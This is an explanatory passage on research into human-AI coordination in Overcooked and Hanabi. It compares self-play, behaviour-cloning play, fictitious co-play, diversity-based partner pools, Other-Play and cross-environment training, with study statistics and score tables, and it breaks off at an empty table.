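# Learning models of how humans act to support human-AI coordination

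## What does an AI partner need to know about the people it works with?

Human-AI coordination is the problem of building AI agents that work well with people on a shared task, such as cooking in a video game, driving through traffic or playing a card game as a team. The result depends on what both the agent and the person do, so a move that seems good on its own can still get in the person's way. Researchers often give the agent a human model, which predicts how likely a person is to take each possible action in a given situation. Much of the research concerns where that model should come from and whether an agent can coordinate well without one.

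Models of how people act also matter for learning what people value, because inferring a goal from behaviour requires assuming how the two are linked, and if that assumption is wrong, the inferred goal will be too. They matter for oversight because some schemes for supervising capable AI systems replace a human overseer with a learned predictor, so the supervision is only as good as the predictions.

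### A kitchen with two cooks

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduces a test bed based on the video game Overcooked. Two players control cooks in a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Both players get 20 points for each delivery. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, for instance by putting an onion on a counter.

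In one scene, a person stands near a dish dispenser and a finished soup, while the AI agent faces a different pot that is not yet full. The layout makes the person better placed to add onions and the agent better placed to deliver soup, so the best joint plan is for the person to turn around and get an onion while the agent fetches a dish and serves. But the person seems about to pick up a dish. If the agent plans as though the person will play optimally, it will keep walking to its own dish dispenser, and both will go after the same soup while nobody fills the other pot.

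In reinforcement learning, the state is everything about the kitchen at one moment, including where the cooks stand, what they hold, and what is in each pot. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in every state. Reward is the number the task gives, here 20 per soup. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes two ways to learn a policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more reward, while imitation learning adjusts it to match demonstrations.

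Because both cooks receive the same reward, the kitchen is a common-payoff game. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, write such a game as a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the next state from the two players' actions, and one shared reward function R. The quantity to maximise is the expected return:

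J(agent, partner) = the expected value of Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t, b_t)

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t and b_t are the two players' actions, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. J takes two policies, so an agent's score depends on its partner. Since people differ, the target is the average of J over the distribution of people the agent might meet. Nobody knows that distribution. According to Yu and colleagues, developers construct or learn an approximation and train against that.

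The policy that maximises J for one particular partner is the best response to that partner. If the person in the kitchen scene really is going for a dish, the agent's best response is presumably to fetch the missing onion. Finding a best response is comparatively easy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) includes a theorem that the problem becomes a single-agent one when the other players are fixed and known, because the partner's choices are then part of how the environment behaves, like the cooking time of the soup. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that, with accurate predictions of what a human partner will do, coordinating with that partner reduces to learning a best response. They add that most work on predicting human decisions has dealt with very simple settings, such as one-off choices and small matrix games.

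### Why self-play suits opponents better than teammates

A developer with no data on people can still train an agent by self-play, in which the agent learns from repeated games with copies of itself. Self-play produced the superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but it gives the agent experience with only one kind of partner. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents that Carroll and colleagues trained learned to use only the top pot, whereas people use both. While the person filled the bottom pot, the agent waited for them to deliver soup from the top one. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use.

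Yet a Go program that has only played itself also faces distribution shift when it plays a human, and it still wins. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small game trees. In both, the AI chooses left or right, then the person chooses left or right, and the game ends with a payoff.

In the competitive tree, the person wants the AI's payoff to be as low as possible, so the AI rates each of its moves by the worst reply. Going right guarantees at least 3, the payoff if the person answers left, and going left guarantees no more than that. The AI therefore goes right, expecting 3. The person mistakenly answers right, and the AI gets 7.

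In the shared-payoff tree, both players want a high payoff, so the AI rates each of its moves by the person's best reply. It goes left because that can lead to 8. The person makes a mistake here too and answers left, so both players get 1, the worst payoff in the tree.

The competitive case rests on the minimax guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, let v be the highest expected return the agent can guarantee against any opponent. A policy that guarantees v earns at least that much in expectation, even if the agent is entirely wrong about how the human will play. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) explains that if self-play training converges, it converges to an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and that in two-player zero-sum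 games every equilibrium policy has the minimax guarantee.

In games whose only equilibrium requires randomising, such as rock-paper-scissors, naive self-play with a single network cycles around the equilibrium without converging. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that the average of the policies over training converges in such cases, while the final policy does not. An equilibrium policy also guarantees only a minimum result, and a player who knew the opponent's weaknesses could win by more.

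Self-play in a common-payoff game can also reach an equilibrium, but the AI gets the equilibrium return only if its partner plays the matching strategy. Computing the worst case over possible teammates would be nearly useless, since in Overcooked, for example, the worst teammate blocks the only passage and no soup gets served. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone doesn't guarantee good results with people, even with infinite computing power and memory.

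They also report something close to a controlled comparison in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's support to gain it. An earlier agent called DORA, which learned without human data, reached superhuman strength in a two-player zero-sum version. In the full seven-player game, it plays poorly with agents other than itself. Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition, so it doesn't fully match the shared-payoff tree, but the result is hard to attribute to a weak learning method.

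Self-play can still work without the guarantee. It has worked in six-player poker, which is highly adversarial. According to *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), one reason is that strategies from self-play carry over to new players if the game is close enough, in a precise sense, to a collection of two-player contests. Mixed teams of people and AI agents have also done well in the video games Dota 2 and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that the agents' individual skill may explain those successes more than coordination does.

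### Conventions

Even two players who make no mistakes can fail together if they follow different conventions. A convention is an arbitrary but shared way of acting that works only if both partners follow it, such as driving on the left or the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich define it as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game. Two conventions are incompatible if the players are not in equilibrium when one follows the first and the other follows the second. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic simulation, agents from separate training runs learned to drive on different sides of the road. The agents scored well with the partners they had trained with and worse with agents from other runs.

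Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with ten identical levers. Two players each pull one without consulting, and they earn a point if they pick the same one. Copies of an agent trained together learn to pick the same lever and score every time. Players who haven't trained together can only guess, so they match one time in ten. More training does not help, because the rules give no reason to prefer any lever over another.

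Richer games allow conventions that are far harder to guess. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card is playable, which no human would immediately understand. People also have their own conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures reliance on conventions by computing, for every card played, the exact probability of failure given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Human players on one online platform failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicts. Among the agents compared, those that relied most on conventions had learned without human games, and they failed about 22 points less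 often than predicted.

Those totals look close, but most of the human advantage comes from one rare situation, a hint that points to a card other than the one it touches. For colour hints of this kind, the margin was 61 points for people and 14 for the agents. The platform's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so the figures describe trained players and not people in general. A partner who only hints at playable cards would also produce a positive margin. Still, an agent that joined this community knowing only the rules would miss much of what its partners were telling it.

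### Where a human model comes from

The easiest human model to build assumes that the person plays optimally. It requires only the rules and the reward function, with no human data, and the computation that finds the agent's plan also predicts what the person will do. But if the person doesn't play optimally, relying on this model can lead to a poor result, such as the payoff of 1 in the shared-payoff tree. The model also can't predict which policy the person will choose when several are equally good, as with the levers.

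A softer assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational: they choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. In symbols,

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

where Q(s,a) is the return the person can expect after taking action a in state s. The parameter β sets how reliable the person is. As *Human irrationality* (2021) explains, β = 0 gives uniformly random choices, and the choices approach perfect optimality as β grows without limit. Take the shared-payoff tree after the AI has gone left, where the person chooses between 8 and 1. With β = 1 the model predicts the right choice 99.9% of the time. With β = 0.1 it predicts the right choice only about two times in three, which makes the left branch worth about 5.7 on average. An agent that planned with the lower value would turn right if that side offered a dependable 6.

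The exponential form has some justification beyond convenience. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that it is the maximum-entropy distribution that fits certain constraints from observed behaviour, which roughly means that it assumes as little as possible beyond those constraints. It can also describe an agent when working out the best choice takes effort.

The Boltzmann model is useful in practice because it can predict behaviour in new environments without extensive data, provided the reward is known and people act reasonably close to optimally. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) shows where it fails. A person can walk to work by route A, B or C, and B is the shortest. After the person takes A for four days, the model still predicts B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each departure from the optimum as an independent random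 error, whereas real people have habits. Laidlaw and Dragan found that in some environments the model predicted human behaviour no better than a random baseline.

Behaviour cloning makes no assumption about people's goals. It uses ordinary supervised learning to train a model on recordings of people acting, so that the model gives high probability to the action the person took in each recorded state. The model can learn habits, conventions and characteristic mistakes without anyone having to specify them, which neither of the reward-based models can do. However, it needs recordings from the task at hand, and its predictions are reliable only near the states those recordings cover.

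The human model is therefore also subject to distribution shift. Suppose the cloned model makes an uncharacteristic move with probability ε at each step of a task T steps long. One such move can lead to states that no recording covers, where the model may go wrong for all the remaining steps. Adding up the steps at risk gives about εT²/2, which is why worst-case error grows with the square of the task's length, as *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) states. DAgger reduces this growth to linear by collecting correct actions for the states that the learner itself reaches, which for a human model means going back to people for more data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites more recent theory that identifies settings where guarantees need not worsen with length at all. The failure does occur in practice. The cloned cooks that Carroll and colleagues used as training partners for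 their agents sometimes got stuck walking into each other, and the researchers had to add a rule that made a cook move at random after three steps in the same place.

How much structure to build into a model of a person is partly an empirical question. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) compared learned "black-box" predictors with a structured "theory of mind" model in a driving task. The black-box predictors could fail to improve even with a lot of data, unless the data came from the right distribution. The structured model transferred better to a new system, and it stayed useful even when the human did not behave as it assumed. That robustness was partly luck, because the model's wrong predictions worked well with a planner that looked only a short way ahead. They might not work as well with a planner that looks further ahead.

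## Does training against a model of human play make a better partner?

A human model cloned from a handful of games will be wrong fairly often, and in 2019 it was unclear whether practising with such a model would help an agent more than practising without any human model. Carroll and colleagues tested this in their simplified version of Overcooked, which has since become a public benchmark, *Overcooked-AI*. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with new partners.

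### Five kitchens and two cloned cooks

The experiment used five layouts, each making a different part of teamwork hard. Cramped Room is a small shared space where the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others, so a good pair divides the work to match. In Coordination Ring, the cooks must travel between the bottom left and top right corners without blocking each other. Forced Coordination removes the collisions, but neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can easily miss the efficient method, which is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

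Carroll and colleagues collected training data by having pairs of people play the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They discarded games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could score alone, which was 220 points, or 11 soups, in Cramped Room. This left between 12 and 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 steps long.

The researchers randomly divided these games into two groups and cloned a human model from each. Model B served as a training partner, and model H was the human proxy, which stood in for a real person at test time. Because every game has two players, each group contained about 18,000 recorded decisions, and the researchers held back 15% of them to check the model's predictions.

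Both models were small neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and fewer than 9,000 weights in total. Because there was so little data, the researchers gave them 64 hand-designed features instead of the full state of the kitchen. The features include the positions of the other player, the nearest onion and the nearest finished soup relative to the cook. They describe only the present moment, so the cloned cook can't learn a partner's habits during a game. The cloned cook also kept the rule that made it move at random when stuck.

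In the first three layouts, most of the models scored about as well as an average person when paired with copies of themselves. They did significantly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. From five versions of each model, the researchers hand-picked a pair in which H scored slightly higher than B, to reproduce the usual situation in which a cloned model plays somewhat worse than the person it copies.

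### Practising with the model

Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, later named the training method "behavioral cloning play". It puts B inside the simulator. At each step the simulator draws the partner's action b from B and applies it together with the agent's action a. From the agent's side, the chance of moving from state s to state s′ is

P_B(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b B(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

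where P on the right is the game's own transition function. The sum runs over everything the partner might do, which leaves the single-agent problem of finding a best response to B. Carroll and colleagues solved it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

Soups are rare early in training, so the researchers added small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot or picking up a dish while a soup cooks, and gradually reduced these rewards to zero.

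The other difficulty was that in most layouts, an agent that trained with B from the start never became a good cook, because B was competent enough to earn the shared reward on its own. The researchers therefore started with pure self-play, steadily reduced its share, and finished with B as the only partner. In Cramped Room, the shift began after 500,000 steps and was complete after 3 million. This wasn't necessary in Forced Coordination, because B can't earn anything there without the agent's help.

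### Results with the human proxy

Carroll and colleagues compared this agent with four others. The first had trained in ordinary self-play. The second came from population-based training, in which three agents practised with one another. Periodically, a copy of the best agent, with slightly altered training settings, replaced the worst. The third, the imitation agent, was B itself, used as a player. The fourth, the "gold standard" agent, had trained like the behaviour-cloning agent but with H, the same partner it would meet in the test.

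Each agent then played games of 400 steps with H. The self-play and population-trained agents, which did very well when paired with themselves, struggled to match even the imitation agent. The behaviour-cloning agent did better than both and came closer to the gold standard.

The gold standard matters because H is a flawed cook, and any team that includes it will lose some points. In the notation of the expected return J, the loss that comes from practising with the wrong model is

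J(gold standard, H) − J(agent, H)

This difference was large for the self-play agent, so the proxy's mistakes can't explain the whole drop in its score. For the behaviour-cloning agent, the difference comes from the mismatch between B and H. But B and H share a design and learned from the same pool of players, and Carroll and colleagues expected them to resemble each other more than either resembles a real person, so the test with H is fairly easy.

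A separate experiment replaced reinforcement learning with planning, which was computationally feasible in only two layouts. One planner computed a near-optimal joint plan for both cooks, carried out the first step, observed its partner's action and then planned again. It outscored the self-play agents when paired with a copy of itself, but its score fell sharply when it was paired with the human model H, largely because it planned for optimal movement and H was much slower.

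A planner with the exact model H did well with H. A planner with B, the slightly wrong model, often scored little or nothing because the two cooks got stuck in loops. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had made all the players deterministic, so the human models always took their most probable action. Suppose B predicts that the partner will step aside, and the planner waits for it. If H also waits, nothing changes, and the planner computes the same plan at the next step. Some randomness would probably have ended many of these loops. The reinforcement learning agent had practised with a version of B whose actions included some randomness, and it coped with the same kind of error.

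### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with a self-play, population-trained or behaviour-cloning agent. Teams with the behaviour-cloning agent scored higher than teams with either of the other agents in three layouts, and about as high as the better of those teams in the remaining two. In some cases they also outscored pairs of people.

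Agent type affected reward (analysis of variance, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise comparisons, reward was higher with the behaviour-cloning agent than with the self-play agent (p = .01) or the population-trained agent (p < .01).

These p-values are probably somewhat too small. The analysis reports 224 degrees of freedom with only 60 people, so it evidently counted each game as a separate observation, and five games by one person are unlikely to be fully independent.

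The result also depends on which games are included. Participants knew that their partner was an AI agent, and many ignored the task and got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. The researchers removed these games along with the broken ones, 41 in all. When they put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over population-based training held, but the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). They report an overall effect of F(2,250) = 4.10 with p < .01 for this second analysis, though that F value corresponds to a p of about .02. Excluding uncooperative games makes sense if the aim is to measure teamwork, but a deployed agent would still have to deal with people who behave this way.

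The gain was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents always carried a soup to the counter by the same route, even when a person stood in the way. People learned to move, but the proxy couldn't, so it kept colliding with these agents. Such adaptation helps rigid agents most, since a flexible agent leaves less for the person to work around.

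### What the agents did differently

In Asymmetric Advantages, the behaviour-cloning agent used both pots, depending on the situation, while the self-play agent used only one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually kept to one direction for each part of the task. People had no such preference, and when they collided with these agents, the collisions continued until the person gave way. The behaviour-cloning agent could lead or follow. When carrying a dish to collect a soup, it took the shorter path even if someone was in the way, but when carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the person's route. The researchers present these as informal observations, without counts.

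They also measured how well each policy predicted what people did in the study, using cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the action the person actually took. An even guess among the six actions scores log 6, or about 1.8. The self-play and population-trained policies often gave high probability to the wrong action, so the researchers counted every p below 0.001 as 0.001, which capped the contribution of a single error at about 6.9. Even with that cap, these policies predicted people poorly, while B and H did reasonably well, so the agents trained without human data had in effect practised with a bad model of humans.

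This may also explain the differences between layouts. The behaviour-cloning agent did best in Cramped Room, in Coordination Ring and from one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages. Carroll and colleagues think the human model was good and the reinforcement learning worked well in these cases. From the other position in Asymmetric Advantages, training went badly and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, B was a very poor human model.

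Another weakness of B was that it was trained on games between two people, and people may play differently with an AI agent. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Carroll and colleagues suggest collecting games between people and the current agent and retraining the human model on those. They also note that their agent couldn't learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt, because B never adapted.

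### A human partner, or just a noisy one?

Carroll and colleagues raise another possible explanation for their result. B acts more randomly than an agent trained in self-play, so the learning agent encounters more varied states. The agent may have improved because of this variety rather than because B behaved like a person.

They think this unlikely because population-based training, which is supposed to make agents more robust, had the same problem as self-play. That is weak evidence, since the population had only three agents and copies of the best kept replacing the worst. A more varied population would have been a better test. Fictitious co-play, a method from Strouse and colleagues, uses one by training an agent with self-play partners saved at different stages of learning.

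Their other reason is stronger. A planner computes a new plan from whatever state it is in, so no state is unfamiliar to it, yet the joint planner did badly with H. A wrong assumption about the partner can evidently do serious damage even when no state is unfamiliar. We can't tell from this how much of the self-play agent's loss had the same cause.

The differences between layouts also count somewhat against the rival explanation. If only noise mattered, a poor human model might have helped about as much as a good one, but the advantage mostly disappeared on layouts where B modeled people poorly. The experiment didn't include the direct control, a training partner as noisy as B that doesn't behave like a person.

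Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, later tested the effect of seeing more states during training in the same five kitchens. They trained ten self-play agents separately, let them play in every pairing and saved every tenth state. The agents then continued self-play, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state. The researchers repeated this process ten times during training. No two agents trained together, so they could not develop shared conventions. The table gives average scores for ordinary self-play and for the version that starts from saved states.

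| Kitchen | Self-play, with own copy | Self-play, with other agents | Wider starts, with own copy | Wider starts, with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures with new partners in Overcooked come largely from poor coverage of states during training. That fits the Forced Coordination results very well, but in Coordination Ring, 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained. The agents had also practised from states that their future test partners helped produce, which is more targeted exposure than a noisy partner provides.

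All the partners in this test were AI agents. In Cramped Room, self-play agents did as well with one another as with their own copies, but Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents did worse with people there than behaviour-cloning play agents did. Agents from separate training runs can share habits that people don't have. People can also create states that none of the agents ever reaches. Gessler and colleagues tried Carroll's published agents in Cramped Room and found that when a person left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. Agents trained with a human model did this too, so training with B hadn't exposed them to enough of the kitchen's possible states either.

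In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021), members of the original team tried to fix this by starting training games from states that had occurred in games between people. This helped agents in hand-designed awkward situations, such as when a partner stops moving, but it didn't raise their average score with held-out human models. The score stayed level for agents that had practised with cloned partners and fell for those that had practised with a more structured human model. For agents that already have a human-like training partner, seeing more states seems to help mainly in unusual situations. The experiment doesn't show how much the same method would help agents trained by self-play when they play with people.

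In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested training a single agent on arbitrary layouts, because the variety might force self-play to find general ways of coordinating that people also use. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, 2025) have since trained self-play agents across a vast range of generated kitchens and report good results with real people. Zhang and colleagues report a further gain from adding varied partners.

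## Can an agent learn to work with people without data from people?

An agent that has practised with enough different partners may not need data from people. If those partners cover most of the ways to play a game, a real person's play should fall within that range, and the agent will already know how to respond. Developers then don't have to record games between people, which costs money and raises privacy concerns, or rely on a cloned model that predicts people badly in some kitchens. They can add variety by training more partners.

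The best evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without human data comes from Strouse and colleagues, who trained one this way in 2021. In games with real people, it outscored an agent that had practised with a model trained to imitate people.

### Fictitious co-play

Fictitious co-play (FCP) begins by training 32 agents in self-play. The agents differ only in the random starting weights of their networks, but because each trains separately, they can settle on different conventions.

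The researchers save three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version whose reward was closest to half the final reward, and the finished agent. The earlier versions serve as less skilled partners and require no extra training. This gives a pool of 96 partners.

The researchers then freeze the pool and train a new agent, which plays each game with a partner drawn at random. In the notation of the expected return J, the new agent maximises

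(1/96) · Σ_i Σ_k J(agent, π_{i,k})

where π_{i,k} is partner i at stage k of its training (start, middle or end). The pool takes the place of the unknown distribution of people. Freezing it matters because partners that kept learning would adapt to the agent, and the agent could remain as rigid as one trained in self-play. Nothing tells the agent which partner it has drawn, but its network has a memory, so it can pick up clues as the game goes on.

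Practising with the saved versions more than doubled the FCP agent's score. With a human proxy as its partner, it delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had practised only with the 32 finished partners. When Strouse and colleagues also varied the partners' network designs, the second agent improved to 7.0, but the FCP agent did not improve.

Training with partners from four self-play runs, which give only 12 partners, produced an agent that delivered 8.4 soups, while 128 runs produced one that delivered 10.8. A dozen partners of mixed skill were therefore better practice than 32 skilled ones, which suggests that much of the benefit came from meeting weak partners rather than many conventions. This fits the later study, where people stood still much of the time, as an untrained self-play agent may well do but a fully trained one rarely does.

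### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five kitchens, and played with agents from every training method. In the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues, each person played with only one kind of agent, so differences between people added more noise to the comparison.

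Participants earned ten cents per soup, and the average bonus was $6.74, or a little over three soups per game across all the agents. Teams with the FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with the behaviour-cloning play agent (t(1707) = 7.8), an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together (t = 8.2), or the self-play agent (t = 12.3; all p < .001). People also preferred the FCP agent to each of the others, though only narrowly over the behaviour-cloning play agent (p = .047). In kitchens with two pots, the FCP agent divided its cooking between them about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

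However, the behaviour-cloning agent trained with a partner cloned from very little human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of this data to clone the partner. That is about 6,000 recorded decisions per kitchen, compared with about 18,000 for each model in the 2019 study. They report that their cloned models performed about as well as the earlier ones. Even so, the study compares using no human data with using very little, so it doesn't show how an agent would do after practising with a model cloned from hundreds of games.

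The researchers also used human data to develop the FCP agent. They built the human proxy from the other half of the recordings and chose the size of the partner population by looking at scores with that proxy. A developer without recordings would have to make such choices another way.

The method also requires a known reward. Strouse and colleagues warn that any method that uses no human data may produce a bad partner if the reward poorly matches how people approach a task.

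### Making the partners differ

FCP leaves the differences between partners to chance. Separate training runs may all arrive at the same convention, or there may be too many conventions for 32 runs to cover. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an example of the second problem. Four agents start in the centre of a small grid, and each must reach a different goal. They can divide the four goals among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other runs. FCP raised the second score only to 236.

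Several methods therefore reward partners for being different. Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) adds a bonus to the task reward in each state:

R + α · H(π̄)

Here π̄ is the average of all the partners' action probabilities in that state, H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose one partner always turns left at a fork and another always turns right. Each is perfectly predictable, but their average is an even split, so both get the bonus. The weakness is that two identical partners who each toss a coin at the fork have the same average, so they get the same bonus.

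LIPO and CoMeDi avoid this by penalising compatibility. Each new partner i tries to score well with a copy of itself and badly with an existing partner j, roughly by maximising

J(π_i, π_i) − λ · J(π_i, π_j)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Partners that have merely learned to play at random gain little, since they do badly with their own copies too. But a partner can satisfy this objective by sabotage. It might learn a telltale opening move, cooperate with anyone who makes the same move and stop cooking with everyone else. An agent would learn little about conventions from such a partner.

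CoMeDi counters this with "mixed play". It creates starting situations by mixing moves the new partner makes with a copy of itself and moves it makes with a different partner, then rewards it for playing well with its copy from there. The new partner can therefore no longer infer from an odd situation that it is playing with a different partner, and sabotage would lower its own reward.

All these partners still have the goal of delivering soup. People may have other preferences, such as a dislike of carrying onions, and may act on them even when this loses the team points. Hidden-utility self-play (HSP), introduced by Yu and colleagues in 2023, trains partners with private rewards. One cook learns to maximise a reward that puts random weights on events, such as picking up a dish or putting an onion in a pot, while the other learns to maximise the real reward. The researchers keep a varied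 selection of the resulting partners and train the final agent as a best response to a pool that includes them. Unlike an untrained network, which makes aimless mistakes, these partners have consistent biases.

Kang and colleagues use another kind of bias. They pick a random game state and penalise the partner for coming near it, which forces the partner to find another way to do the task. In the four-goal game, an agent that practised with such partners scored 957 with agents from other runs, almost as much as with its own copies.

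A pool with greater measured variety may still include partners that add nothing. Zhang and colleagues measured variety in pools of eight partners with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average policy minus the average entropy of the individual policies. This divergence is zero for the two coin-tossers. Its average over the five kitchens was 0.31 for FCP, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. But in Forced Coordination, two partners in the MEP pool were almost identical, with a divergence of 0.005 between them.

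Newer work often combines these ideas. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes a pool of 16 self-play partners that uses both the Jensen–Shannon measure and saved versions from partway through training. The test partners come from a second pool made the same way, so the test checks whether an agent can handle new partners of a familiar type, which may not include people.

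### Removing arbitrary conventions

Other researchers try to stop agents from forming arbitrary conventions in the first place. "Other-Play", from Hu and colleagues, uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, for instance, swapping the names of two colours changes nothing that matters. During training, the agent plays with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled by a random symmetry φ, and it maximises

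E_φ [ J(π, φ(π)) ]

Suppose that in the game with ten levers, two players score 1 point if they both choose the same one of nine levers, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. Self-play agents will probably settle on one of the nine. Other-Play treats those nine as interchangeable, so two players who each aim for one of them match only one time in nine and expect about 0.11 points. Both players can identify the tenth lever however the levers are labelled, so they can both choose it and score 0.9. Agents trained separately with Other-Play will also choose the tenth lever.

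The method needs someone to identify the symmetries, and it removes only the conventions that depend on them. In Coordination Ring, moving clockwise and anticlockwise are interchangeable only if the kitchen is its own mirror image, including the positions of the pots and the serving counter.

Off-belief learning, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no list of symmetries. The agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, but it assumes that both players will play well from now on. Suppose a partner in Hanabi hints that one of the agent's cards is red. Under a convention, the hint might also mean that the agent's newest card is playable. But if the agent treats the hint as random, it learns only which of its cards are red, and it then plays as well as it can with that information.

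This procedure doesn't depend on accidents of training, so separate runs should end up playing the same way. Researchers can also repeat the procedure, with each new agent interpreting its partner's moves as if the previous agent had made them. Some conventions then return, but they follow from the rules and the fixed starting point.

Hu and colleagues reported preliminary results in which Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents when playing Hanabi with people. Other-Play removes the agent's arbitrary conventions, but people still have their own, such as the system that online Hanabi players teach one another.

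### Many kitchens with one partner

Conventions can also be hard to form when the task keeps changing. A habit such as "always use the top pot" is useless in a kitchen where the top wall has no pot. Cross-environment cooperation (CEC), the method from Jha and colleagues, uses this idea to test the 2019 conjecture that self-play on many layouts would teach general ways of coordinating. The agent plays only with itself, but in a new kitchen m each time, and maximises

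E_m [ J_m(agent, agent) ]

where J_m is the expected return in kitchen m.

The first test used a small grid game in which two players must go to different target squares. CEC agents trained on random arrangements of players and targets. In an unseen arrangement, pairs of CEC agents from separate training runs earned 0.93 of the maximum, compared with about 0.96 for a perfect partner. Ordinary self-play agents did badly even in the arrangement they had trained on, because their conventions clashed.

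For Overcooked, the researchers built a generator that can produce about 10^17 solvable kitchens and trained each agent for three billion steps. They excluded the five standard kitchens from training, but the generator reuses their walls and varies the positions of the pots, ingredients, dishes and serving counters. The test kitchens were therefore more familiar to the agents than a reader might assume from the 10^17 figure.

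With partners from other training runs, CEC agents averaged about 131 points in the standard kitchens, more than FCP agents that had trained in each kitchen. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the FCP agents scored zero. This is unsurprising, since each had learned routes through a single kitchen, but it shows that training with varied partners does not prepare agents for a new kitchen.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, half of whom played in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. CEC agents scored significantly higher with them than FCP agents did (p < .001), despite never having trained in either kitchen. They scored lower than agents trained in the test kitchens with E3T, a self-play method in which the partner acts partly at random and the agent learns to predict its actions.

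People nevertheless rated the CEC agents as more adaptive and less frustrating than the others, and collided with them least. The researchers think these agents get out of the way even when the person has a poor plan, which makes them pleasant to work with but means the pair makes fewer soups.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) compares two ways to choose the kitchen layouts an agent trains on, by the agent's return or by its regret (how far its return falls short of the best possible). Choosing by return gave better scores with a human proxy in all five unseen test layouts.

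### Where varied kitchens were not enough

Even in the small grid game, the CEC agents' score fell from 0.93 to 0.40 when Jha and colleagues added a second acceptable pair of target squares, so that the players also had to agree on which pair to use. The CEC agents still scored higher than FCP, which got 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in a foraging task where two players must meet at the same one of two locations. CEC agents coped with changes in the locations when they played with a familiar partner, but their score dropped with an unfamiliar one. Changing the locations evidently hadn't stopped each agent from forming its own habits about which one to choose.

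Kang and colleagues also retrained several methods in the standard kitchens. The table gives the average scores when agents from separate runs of the same method play together.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
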